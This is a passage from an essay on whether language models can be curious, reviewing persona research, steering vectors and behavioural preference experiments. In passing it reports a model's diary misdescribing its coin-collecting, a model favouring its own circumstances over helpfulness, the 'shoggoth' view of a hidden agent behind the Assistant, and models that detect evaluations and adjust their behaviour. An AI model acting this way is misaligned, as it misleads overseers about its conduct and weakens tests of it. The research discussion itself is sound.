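This seems a good reply to the simple crawler, but it gets weaker as crawlers improve. Engineers can program a crawler to return more often to pages that change, to delay visits that would overload a small website, and to prioritise the most useful links when it can't visit them all. Such a crawler adjusts where it looks according to what it has found, and it balances the search against other considerations. The reply could also exclude too much, because a standard strict enough to rule out every crawler may also rule out bees. Young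 bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they start to forage, but their repertoire is also fairly narrow.

A defender of the functional account should probably admit that the trait comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel could easily accept this, and could say that an ordinary crawler matches so little of the stereotype that calling it curious would be silly, while a bee matches more. The defender must then accept that some future crawler might be slightly curious. This sounds odd, but because that crawler would do much more than crawl, it is less absurd than the original objection made it seem.

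A language model clearly has more breadth than a crawler, and one with tools can also be more flexible, since it can check a calendar and then ask a person if the calendar doesn't help. Integration is harder to judge from one conversation, but the administrator could learn something about it by changing the circumstances. If she said she had a meeting in two minutes, a model that weighs its inquiries against other aims would give her the totals and perhaps leave its question about the Tuesdays for later. If she had already said that the ward closes on Tuesdays, the model would have no reason to ask about them, though it might ask about an admission recorded on one.

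## The case that the trait belongs to a character the model plays

Sherlock Holmes is curious about cigar ash and footprints. Arthur Conan Doyle didn't need to care about either to write him, but he had to know what a man who did care would notice and ask. Some researchers think of language models in a similar way. On this view, when the hospital administrator's model asked about the missing Tuesdays, the network was generating the words of a character, a helpful assistant, and if anyone was curious, it was that character. It could then be true both that a neural network can't want to know anything and that the assistant is curious.

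### From role play to persona selection

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose role play as a way to use ordinary psychological words about chatbots without treating the chatbots as people. They compare a model to an improviser rather than to an actor who has studied a character's history, likes and dislikes before the play opens, because the model's character isn't fixed when a conversation starts. At any moment a range of characters fits the conversation so far, some more probable than others, and each new line narrows the range.

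Suppose the administrator had had the model generate its reply ten times. The speaker might ask about the Tuesdays in seven replies and only give the totals in the other three. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, before the reply there was only a probability that a curious assistant would appear, and no fact about whether she was talking to one.

Post-training makes some characters far more probable than others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog. They think a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because it can't predict text about people otherwise. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which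 is the one users mainly interact with. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

People who hold this view treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When researchers reworded the training requests to ask for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious, because a person who writes such code on request is only following instructions.

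The same reasoning should apply to curiosity. If developers reward a model for asking about gaps in tables when nobody has mentioned gaps, they make a curious (or conscientious) Assistant more probable, and it may start to ask about odd clauses in contracts too. If every training prompt says "flag any anomalies", the same questions are evidence only of an obedient Assistant. Two models with these different histories might both ask about gaps when the system prompt tells them to, but behave quite differently without that instruction. This is a prediction from the theory, and Marks and colleagues don't report a test of it.

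### How developers train a character

Anthropic described its character training in 2024 but did not disclose the full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete method and tests it on three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

They first write a "constitution", a list of about ten statements the character might make about itself. The humorous assistant, for example, says it isn't afraid to tease people gently. Someone who wanted a curious assistant might write, "When something in a document doesn't add up, I like to find out why."

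In the next stage, distillation, the small model learns from another model, the teacher. With the constitution in its system prompt, the teacher answers thousands of requests in character. The small model answers the same requests without the constitution. Training then makes the small model more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own. If the teacher asked about the Tuesdays and the small model only returned the totals, the small model would become more likely to ask, even without the constitution in its prompt.

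Finally, the partly trained model writes more training text about its own character. It responds a thousand times to each of ten prompts, one of which asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and it holds 2,000 conversations with itself. In one of these, two copies of the sarcastic assistant analyse watching paint dry. Maiya and colleagues train the model on all 12,000 texts so that it learns details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

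Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters in this way, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. None was curious, though they name curiosity among the richer traits they hope the method can instil. They also say that character training changes the manner of a reply more than its content. When a user asks where to buy steroids, for example, their caring, casual and poetic assistants all decline to help, each in its own style. Training for curiosity could therefore teach a model to call every table fascinating without teaching it to notice details such as the Tuesdays.

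### How far a trained character generalises

A curious person is curious about many things, so we want to know whether a character trained on one kind of case behaves the same way in others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, studied this with moral outlooks. They wrote four constitutions for a version of the model Mistral 7B that had no safety training. Three followed ethical theories: consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which relies on moral rules) and virtue ethics. The fourth described an agent subordinate to humans.

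Each new model learned from 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful replies, and the rest were replies to harmful requests, revised to fit one constitution. The harmful requests covered many subjects in the "broad" training but only one, either harassment or illegal acts, in the "narrow" training. Del Pinal and colleagues then asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements, such as "I believe in always following a precise set of rules or moral law".

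Each model received a score from 2 to 8. It got 4 points if it agreed with its own outlook more than with the other three, and fewer if its own outlook ranked lower. It got up to 4 more for how strongly it agreed with that outlook compared with the other models, with the full 4 if it agreed most.

| Outlook in the constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
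| Consequentialism | 8 | 7 |
| Deontology | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate to humans | 4 | 5 |

For the three ethical theories, narrow training alone produced the expected outlook on questions unrelated to harassment or crime. The virtue ethics result is weaker than it looks, because the original model already tended to agree with that theory. The subordinate model's low score after broad training seems to come mainly from hedging, since it openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deferring to authority.

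Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that a character generalises better if the network met many similar characters in pretraining. If so, a curious character might generalise well, because human writing is full of detectives, scientists and small children who keep asking why. But the researchers didn't test curiosity, and they measured a model's outlook by whether it agreed with statements. A model could agree that it loves finding things out without ever following up an oddity in a table. A closer test would be to train a model to follow up oddities in tables, then check whether it also does so in contracts and bird descriptions.

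### Finding a trait inside the network

Researchers can also look for a trait in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes each token. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which represent a trait as a direction in these numbers. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. Researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

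$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without trait}}$$

While the model is writing, they can then add some multiple of $v$ to its activations $h$, which they call steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If curious replies average (5, 2) and incurious ones average (2, 2), then $v$ is (3, 0), and only the first number is related to curiosity. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, steering changes an activation of (2, 4) to (3.5, 4). A negative $\alpha$ moves activations in the opposite direction, which suppresses the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait during a conversation by measuring how far the activations lie along $v$, without changing them.

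The traits Marks and colleagues mention from this work are "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They report that system prompts and training data both move a model along the same vectors. This fits their theory, since assigning a role in a prompt and training the model would both be ways of selecting a character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for 240 traits, including "curious", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma, "curious" lay near one end of the second most important dimension along which the traits varied, with "exploratory" and "generous", while "concise", "efficient" and "closure-seeking" lay at the other end. So Gemma's activations differ in a regular way between curious and incurious speakers. We should expect this if the network is like an author, because Conan Doyle also needed to know how Holmes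 differed from a less curious man. The finding doesn't show which kind of speaker the model produces by default.

Lu and colleagues also had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and calculated an average activation for each role. They subtracted the average across all roles from the average for each model's ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it took on roles more completely. When asked to play an economist and state where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but after steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

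Two of Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the ordinary Assistant in these models isn't especially curious. First, "curious" was not among the five traits closest to the Assistant in any of the three models, though with 240 traits it might still have ranked sixth. Gemma's five included "calm" and "methodical", and Llama's included "patient" and "diplomatic". Second, Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete the sentence "I would describe myself as". One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, then used words from a group that included "creative", "curious" and "open-minded" less often, and words like "friendly" and "kind" more often. But Lu and colleagues counted only the first three traits in each completion, so the model may still have listed "curious" after "kind". The results also may not apply to a model like Claude, whose developer trains it to be curious.

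### What would have the trait

If something is curious about the Tuesdays, it could be the weights, which last as long as anyone keeps a copy. But the same weights will produce the lines of a bored clerk if the system prompt specifies one. They are disposed to produce a curious speaker by default and other speakers when prompted. That doesn't make the weights themselves curious, just as writing mostly about detectives doesn't make an author a detective.

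The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to a conversation and its memory, and not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A post about his view, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares such an entity to an Amazon shopping cart. Several computers around the world may keep track of the cart's contents, yet the shopper deals with one cart, and nobody calls it unreal. Chalmers says that these entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which we can attribute to them based on their behaviour, without deciding whether they have real beliefs or desires. The entity in the administrator's conversation might then have a quasi-desire to know about the Tuesdays. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account deals mostly with the mechanics and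 leaves out experience. Anyone who thinks that curiosity is a feeling would probably agree with Congdon.

An entity that exists for only one conversation can still have a trait, just as a glass that someone breaks a minute after making it was fragile for that minute. The entity can be curious if it would also have followed up an odd contract or an unfamiliar bird had either come up, and we can check this by starting other conversations from the same weights and prompt. A more serious problem than brevity is that the entity's character can change during the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that how Assistant-like a reply was depended more on the user's latest message than on how Assistant-like the previous reply had been.

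The remaining candidate is the assistant character, which appears in many conversations at once. People who call Claude curious usually seem to mean this character. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks such characters exist only in users' imaginations, partly because several models may help produce one character in a single conversation. He therefore sees no single thing that could be the character and have a mind. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism and argue against it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. One possible reply to Birch is that several machines can jointly maintain one thing, as they do with the shopping cart.

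Another doubt is whether a character's curiosity is real, since Holmes is curious only in stories. The comparison with fiction is limited, though, because the assistant's inquiries have the same practical effects as a person's. Holmes never gets an answer from anyone outside the stories, but the assistant put its question to a real administrator, who could reply, and with the right tools it could have opened the hospital's real calendar. If anything has the trait, it is probably the assistant character, which would have it because of the weights. But a state of curiosity about the Tuesdays would belong to one conversation.

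### If the role never ends

We say that an actor who plays Sherlock Holmes is only playing a curious man, because he may take no interest in anything once he goes home. But someone might start acting interested in other people at twenty because he thinks it polite. If at sixty he still asks them good questions, remembers their answers and wonders about them when he is alone, it would be odd to insist that he isn't interested. Similarly, if the assistant character governs everything a deployed model does, including which files it opens and how it reasons before it replies, playing a curious character may amount to being curious. Someone who defines a trait by its causes and effects has little reason to disagree.

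This objection is strong, but it assumes that nothing in the system besides the character could have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. In one, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People in the field like to draw this agent as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster wearing a mask. The Assistant's curiosity would then be a pretence, however long the agent kept it up. In another, the network is more like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals itself. There would then be no actor separate from the character, and the objection would succeed.

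They also consider a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which they call a router. Training for user engagement might make the router select whichever character keeps people talking, although no character has that aim. A curious character would then appear only as long as it held the user's attention. This resembles Ross's case of Clement, the scientist whose interest in a question depends on the acclaim it brings him.

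To tell these possibilities apart, we can look at what the model does outside the role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, and it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. They think this counts against a strong shoggoth view, because the model typically shows no sign of goals once it leaves the conversation format. But in another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a sum about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favoured the side that led to the preferred task, whereas its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The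 Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters.

Researchers could adapt this test to curiosity. The coin might determine whether the user will explain the missing Tuesdays or never mention them again, while the Assistant's task stays the same. If the post-trained model favoured the result that leads to the explanation and its base model didn't, the disposition would affect more than the Assistant's own lines.

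Maiya and colleagues told their models to stop any role play and respond in a way "that feels true to your real identity". Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models were more likely to stay in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. A separate program then guessed the character from that second reply. Its accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was as follows.

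| Model | Distillation only | Full character training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Character training can therefore make a character the model's default much more reliably than a system prompt can. But the program identified characters by how the replies read, so a curious character could pass the same test even if only its enthusiastic tone remained.

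A model need not show curiosity in every role to count as curious. A curious actress who plays a bored maid asks no questions on stage, but in the interval she may want to know how the trapdoor works. So we might tell a model to play a clerk who never asks anything, give it the admissions table and the calendar, and see what it looks up. If it checked the Tuesdays anyway, or asked about them once the role had ended, we would have some reason to attribute the curiosity to more than the usual assistant character. If it did neither in many such trials, its curiosity would seem to belong to that character.

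For current models, the role isn't entirely constant anyway. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another model as the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, $\tau$, for how far the activations must lie along the Assistant Axis:

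$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, taken to have length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it. If $\tau$ is 3 and the position is 1, the formula adds 2 to reach 3. If the position is already 5, nothing changes. In tests with prompts that used a role to get harmful replies, applying the formula cut the rate of such replies by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues didn't measure whether curiosity weakened when a model drifted, or returned when they applied the formula.

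Their results do suggest caution about asking a model whether it is really curious, because messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings were among those that moved it furthest from its usual character. Bounded tasks like the administrator's request for monthly totals keep the model in the Assistant character, so her table is a better place to look for the Assistant's curiosity than a long talk with it about its inner life.

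## Does the model seek knowledge for its own sake?

Ross thinks we find out what moves an inquirer by ordinary means. We listen to how she explains her interest, watch whether she inquires when she has no prospect of admiration, and notice whether she takes pleasure in a project's success or in personal glory. We also guess at what she would do if things were different, such as whether she would still care about a topic once it went out of fashion. Ross describes a geologist who wants to understand the natural world only because it might get her a job with an oil company. She could talk about rock formations as warmly as any amateur and not lose interest until the company hired somebody else.

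Motive is the hardest thing to settle about a language model, partly because these checks fit it so unevenly.

A model's statements about itself, such as ChatGPT's denial that it had preferences, are weak evidence. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document describing tests of the new models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked for its self-reports to be checked against evidence of its internal states. This is good advice, even though the request is itself a self-report.

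A deployed model can't seek admiration in quite the way that Ross's Clement does, because no reward reaches its weights. But it might have a habit of writing what human raters liked during training. We can remove the audience, for instance by having an agent work through a folder of files overnight with no user in the conversation, but the habit may persist, just as someone whose parents taught her to lay the table properly may do it when she eats alone.

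The check on pleasure is hard to apply because it is unclear whether models feel anything, but researchers can still look for internal states that play part of pleasure's role. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model's expressed preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotions. Researchers could build on this by letting another agent explain the missing Tuesdays before the model does. If the model's representation of satisfaction grew stronger when the explanation arrived, that would suggest an interest in the answer. If it grew stronger only when the model got the credit, the model would look more like Clement.

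The last check is easier with a model than with a person, because we can give the same model the same table a hundred times, change one circumstance, and count how often each response occurs. With a historian, we can only guess whether they would have studied Weimar without the prospect of a degree.

### Five explanations for one question

Suppose the hospital administrator's model notices that one ward has a racehorse's name, and asks how that came about. There are at least five possible explanations:

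- The model has a disposition to seek knowledge, and the name is something it doesn't know.
- It has a habit of pleasing users, and raters liked assistants that took an interest.
- It is continuing the text in the style of a curious person, as a novelist might.
- It is obeying a prompt that tells it to ask about anything unusual.
- It needs the answer for its task, perhaps to rule out a typing error that would put admissions under the wrong ward.

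Several of these could be true together. They do make different predictions once the circumstances change.

| Explanation | Nobody seems to be reading | Looking costs something | The answer can't help the task | The prompt doesn't mention asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks knowledge | Keeps inquiring | Keeps inquiring until the price gets too high | Keeps inquiring | Keeps inquiring |
| Pleases users | Mostly stops, if it tracks whether anyone will read the result | Mostly stops, unless the user would see the effort | Keeps asking if users tend to enjoy it | Keeps asking |
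| Writes in a curious style | Keeps up the wording | Keeps up the wording but seldom pays | Keeps up the wording | Depends on what the rest of the text resembles |
| Obeys a prompt | Keeps inquiring | Pays as far as the instruction reaches | Keeps inquiring if the instruction covers it | Stops |
| Needs the answer for the task | Keeps inquiring | Pays if the answer is worth it to the task | Stops | Keeps inquiring |

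No single column isolates knowledge-seeking, because in each one a rival explanation predicts the same behaviour. A good test must therefore change several conditions at once. Suppose the agent with few searches left works alone under a plain prompt and uses one of them to look up the racehorse. Obedience and task need would explain that badly, and the other two rival explanations would not explain it very well.

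The rival explanations also differ in what the model would lack. If it really looks things up, but only because users like what it finds, it may still be curious, as Ross's Bond villain is, and lack only the virtue of curiosity. If it merely produces curious wording, it lacks both the trait and the virtue. A model that imitated a curious person so completely that it spent its last search on the racehorse would raise the same question as the actor whose role never ends.

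### How much one observation can tell

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far an observation should move us between explanations. For an explanation $H_i$ and some evidence $E$,

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

We multiply each explanation's starting probability by how likely it made the evidence, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the prompt is plain and the answer is no use to the task, which leaves three explanations. Before observing the model, we assign a probability of 0.2 to knowledge-seeking, 0.5 to pleasing users and 0.3 to curious style. The model then asks a follow-up question in a chat, which has a probability of 0.8 under each explanation. Later it makes an inquiry that takes considerable effort and has no apparent reader. The probability of that is 0.6 under knowledge-seeking,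 0.1 under pleasing users and 0.2 under curious style.

| Explanation | At the start | After the chat question | Start × likelihood of the costly inquiry | After the costly inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks knowledge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Pleases users | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Writes in a curious style | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The chat question doesn't change the probabilities of the three explanations, and a thousand more like it wouldn't either, as long as all three predict them equally well. The inquiry that requires the model to give something up raises the probability of knowledge-seeking from 0.20 to about 0.52 (0.12 / 0.23).

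If the model had passed up the inquiry that required a sacrifice, the likelihoods would have been 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, and the probability of knowledge-seeking would have dropped to about 0.10. A second such inquiry would raise it from 0.52 to about 0.81, provided it was independent evidence. An odd clause in a contract would be a better second trial than the same racehorse table, because repeating the table would mostly give evidence about that table.

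These results depend on the likelihoods, which are guesses. Someone who thinks that a habit of pleasing persists without an audience would raise the 0.1 to perhaps 0.5, and the probability of knowledge-seeking after the inquiry that required a sacrifice would then be about 0.28. The example still shows that we should look for situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour, which most chat conversations don't provide.

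### Agents with nothing to do

One way to test this is to give the model no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which became its input for the next cycle. The agent could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations.

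In seven runs, including all those with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents set themselves a project and worked through it. In four, they ran experiments on their own thinking. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

In one o3 run, the agent's behaviour looks a lot like curiosity. It started from how ants follow scent trails to food and considered adding a "negative pheromone" to warn ants off a path. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the code, so it traced the program by hand and found four bugs. A run with Gemini 2.5 Pro also somewhat resembles real inquiry. The agent predicted that its first act in the next cycle would be to message the operator, found that it had consulted its own notes instead, and redesigned the experiment to predict kinds of action.

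However, the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. The o3 agent then gave its objective as building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", repeating the prompt's wording. Obedience therefore explains much of this behaviour. A fairer test might tell agents that they may do anything, including nothing, and count how many still chose to study ants.

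The agents also had few ways to learn anything new. Their tools reached only their own memories and the operator, so the o3 agent could reason about ants but couldn't gather new facts about them. Reasoning alone can still produce knowledge, as it does in mathematics, so this limit doesn't rule out knowledge-seeking. The models differed widely in how often they wrote to the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7. An agent may have written to learn something, or because its training prepared it to converse with a person.

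Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and makes no claim about self-awareness. The models could still be curious, but a tendency to write about their own nature whenever nobody sets a task would show a rather narrow curiosity, whereas Ross's hiker, Hamish, wonders about earthquakes rather than himself.

### Learning when nothing rewards it

A game borrowed from cognitive science comes closer to testing whether a model will learn something for its own sake. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people who had played the game. The player is an apprentice alchemist with 144 free turns. On each turn she picks one of six potions to brew, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and sees either the potion or an empty flask. After the last turn she takes an unannounced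 test on every recipe, and she gets no extra pay or course credit for having learned them.

A player who only wants to see potions appear can find one recipe and brew it 144 times. If she wants to know the recipes, she has to keep trying new ones after she has mastered others, even though many of her attempts will leave the flask empty.

People brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns and scored 64% on the surprise test for those potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while playing but dropped sharply on the test, because they had tended to repeat a solution they already had. Both also chose the easier two-ingredient potions more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, explored, went back over the recipes in cycles as people do, and scored almost perfectly on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout but improved when acrobatic moves replaced the potions,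 so its trouble may have had more to do with the game than with what it was inclined to learn.

The result for GPT-5 is fairly good evidence against a strong disposition to seek knowledge, at least in that setting. It mostly didn't explore, even though exploring would have led to only a few failed potions. But Molinaro and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and asking it to think step by step reduced the drop at the test. Telling models to act as the human participants changed little.

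Gemini's result is hard to interpret because Gemini might have been preparing for a test. Experiments in which someone learns recipes very often end with a test of those recipes, and a model trained on a great many psychology papers might expect one. The university students might have expected one too, although Molinaro and colleagues say that the students' efforts were largely intrinsically motivated, which is probably right.

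### Paying to get in

Animal researchers measure how much a hen wants something by testing how heavy a door she will push through to reach it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted the idea for three Claude models. First they asked each model what it would like to talk about, in three slightly different ways and a hundred times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. Then they built a virtual corridor with four rooms. One held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held letters with coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the model.

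Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it could move freely between rooms. In the second, it had 200 coins, and once it had read four letters, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room of criticism cost 2. In the third, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the room of criticism earned 20.

| Share of letters read in the favourite room | Free | Costly | Other rooms pay more |
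|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |

In the free condition, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was at 26%, close to the roughly 25% expected from random choice. When the rooms paid, it mostly chose the criticism.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25% is a lot when the price is ten times higher, since a rational buyer might be expected to give up the favourite room almost entirely. But the price may not have been much of a sacrifice. They never told the models what coins were for, and the coins bought nothing except entry to rooms. After paying to enter a room, a model could read as many letters as it liked, although Sonnet 4 seems not to have understood this. Opus 4 still had at least 128 of its 200 coins at the end of every costly session for which they recorded a final balance. It also read more letters from the favourite room than before, 6.0 per session against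 4.6, and that room's share fell only because Opus 4 read more letters overall.

The paying condition is more revealing because the coins were just as useless there, yet they still drew two of the three models away from their favourite topics. Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its time entering and leaving the best-paid room, and collected about 1,150 coins in ten minutes. If curiosity had been a strong motive in these models, a meaningless score should not have displaced it so easily.

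One Sonnet 4 session bears directly on Ross's first check. The model kept returning to the room of criticism and wrote that there was "something almost magnetic about confronting these voices". By then it had stopped reading the letters and was only collecting coins, ending up with 1,162. Anyone who read only its diary would have thought it was bravely interested in its critics. People also deceive themselves in this way, which is why Ross wants us to interpret what they say in light of what they do.

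A more basic problem with treating the favourite room as evidence of curiosity is that the letters were messages from users, which the model had to answer. A preference for letters about consciousness is therefore a preference for talking about consciousness, and plenty of people like talking about subjects they have no wish to learn about. A small change to the design would help, with one room holding answers to questions that had come up earlier in the session and another holding equally pleasant letters with nothing new in them.

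### What models choose to work on

Anthropic also tests which tasks its models prefer. In its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, it offered the model pairs of tasks and recorded its choices, according to *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on those tests. The model avoided harmful tasks, slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones, and slightly preferred tasks that let it write anything. Its choices had no measurable connection with subject matter, whereas we would expect an agent with intellectual interests to prefer some subjects to others.

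The newer models look different. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of parts of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tended to prefer harder tasks, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between difficulty and preference. (A correlation of 0.5 means that difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the variation in preference.) It was also the first of the six models compared to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve more agency, such as exploring on its own. Its favourites were high-stakes ethical dilemmas, examining its own nature, and inventing fictional worlds.

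A preference for hard problems could come from a love of finding things out, but it could also come from a wish to look clever, and in a model it might come from training that rewarded solving hard problems. The list of favourite tasks doesn't settle the matter, because building an imaginary world is different from finding out about the real one. A preference for tasks that involve exploring is more relevant, but it only shows which tasks the model chooses. We would also want to see whether the model goes on exploring after it has enough to complete the task.

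The trade-offs test more directly whether the model is only trying to please users. Given a choice between some improvement in its own circumstances and a minor gain in helpfulness, Mythos Preview chose the improvement 83% of the time, more often than any other model in the comparison. A model that was only trying to please users should have chosen the gain in helpfulness. However, the sacrifice was minor, and Anthropic found the later Mythos 5 somewhat more willing than previous models to put helpfulness first. Neither result concerns knowledge. A comparable test for curiosity would offer the model the explanation of something odd it had just seen, in exchange for giving the user a slightly worse answer. A model that refused could still be curious, because it might have refused in order to be helpful.

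### Ignoring what they weren't looking for

A curious agent should at least look at something surprising that it comes across. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They took three sets of computer tasks and put the complete solution to each task where the agent would be working, usually in a file called "solution". They then counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or used it.

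On tasks done by typing commands, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. The gap was much larger on everyday jobs such as managing emails and notes, where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw a help page offering the complete solution in 97.54% of runs and asked for the solution in 0.53%.

Some models might avoid such a file because using it looks like cheating, or because the file looks like a trap. Engländer and colleagues used another model to classify what the agents wrote after seeing the solution. When the agents didn't use the solution, their reasoning generally didn't mention it. The agents could understand the solution, since they used it readily when the researchers put it directly into the user's request.

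On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it came across when its reasoning effort was low and 46% when it was high. Telling agents to investigate every file they found also helped, while giving them a special editing tool made them less likely to look around. Three kinds of extra training meant to make the agents more inquisitive all failed. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A, which are considerably weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those.

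These failures to open the file are stronger evidence against curiosity than successes would have been for it. The file contained the solution to the task, so a diligent agent with no curiosity would have opened it. An agent that ignores something both surprising and useful is unlikely to investigate something that is only surprising.

A different approach is to look at how an agent decides what to investigate. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call a system curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned beyond the current context. Open-ended curiosity also requires the system to choose for itself what to investigate. They argue that current agents don't meet these conditions and mostly vary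 their outputs at random.

The condition about choosing actions can help to tell knowledge-seeking from curious style. One common measure of what an agent can expect to learn from an action $a$ is the expected fall in its uncertainty, $H$:

$$\text{gain}(a) = H_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}\left[H_{\text{after } a}\right]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a ward closure and a fault in the export are equally likely explanations of the missing Tuesdays. That is 1 bit of uncertainty. A reliable calendar would settle it, for a gain of 1 bit. A member of staff whose memory is right nine times in ten would leave about 0.47 bits, for a gain of 0.53. Opening the same table again would gain nothing. An agent that acts in order to learn should go to the calendar. One that writes in a curious style might open the table again and remark on how intriguing it is. (An agent that needed the answer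 for its task would choose the calendar too, so the racehorse would make a better subject.)

Their requirement that learning outlast the context has the same problem as the argument from fixed weights, so it seems too strict for curiosity itself. They also call the category computational rather than behavioural, so behaviour alone can't establish that a system belongs to it. They say that if we can't inspect a system's workings, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity, not that it isn't curious. That seems a sensible description of the Claude models in the corridor.

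### When the model suspects a test

Removing the audience works only if the model takes the audience to be gone. A person alone in a library has good reason to think that nobody is watching, but an agent left alone with a folder of files may suspect that it is being observed, because its training data may include descriptions of such experiments.

Some models notice that they are in an experiment. In Szeider's study, a run of Opus 4.1 began by remarking that it was "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter". In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot sessions, Opus 4 often suggested that the setting was a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It stopped saying so in the main sessions, and Tagliabue and Dung suspect this was because they had changed the tone of the critical letters. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. They also cite research in which leading models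 sometimes detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Anthropic says it investigated this awareness of evaluation in Claude Opus 4.6.

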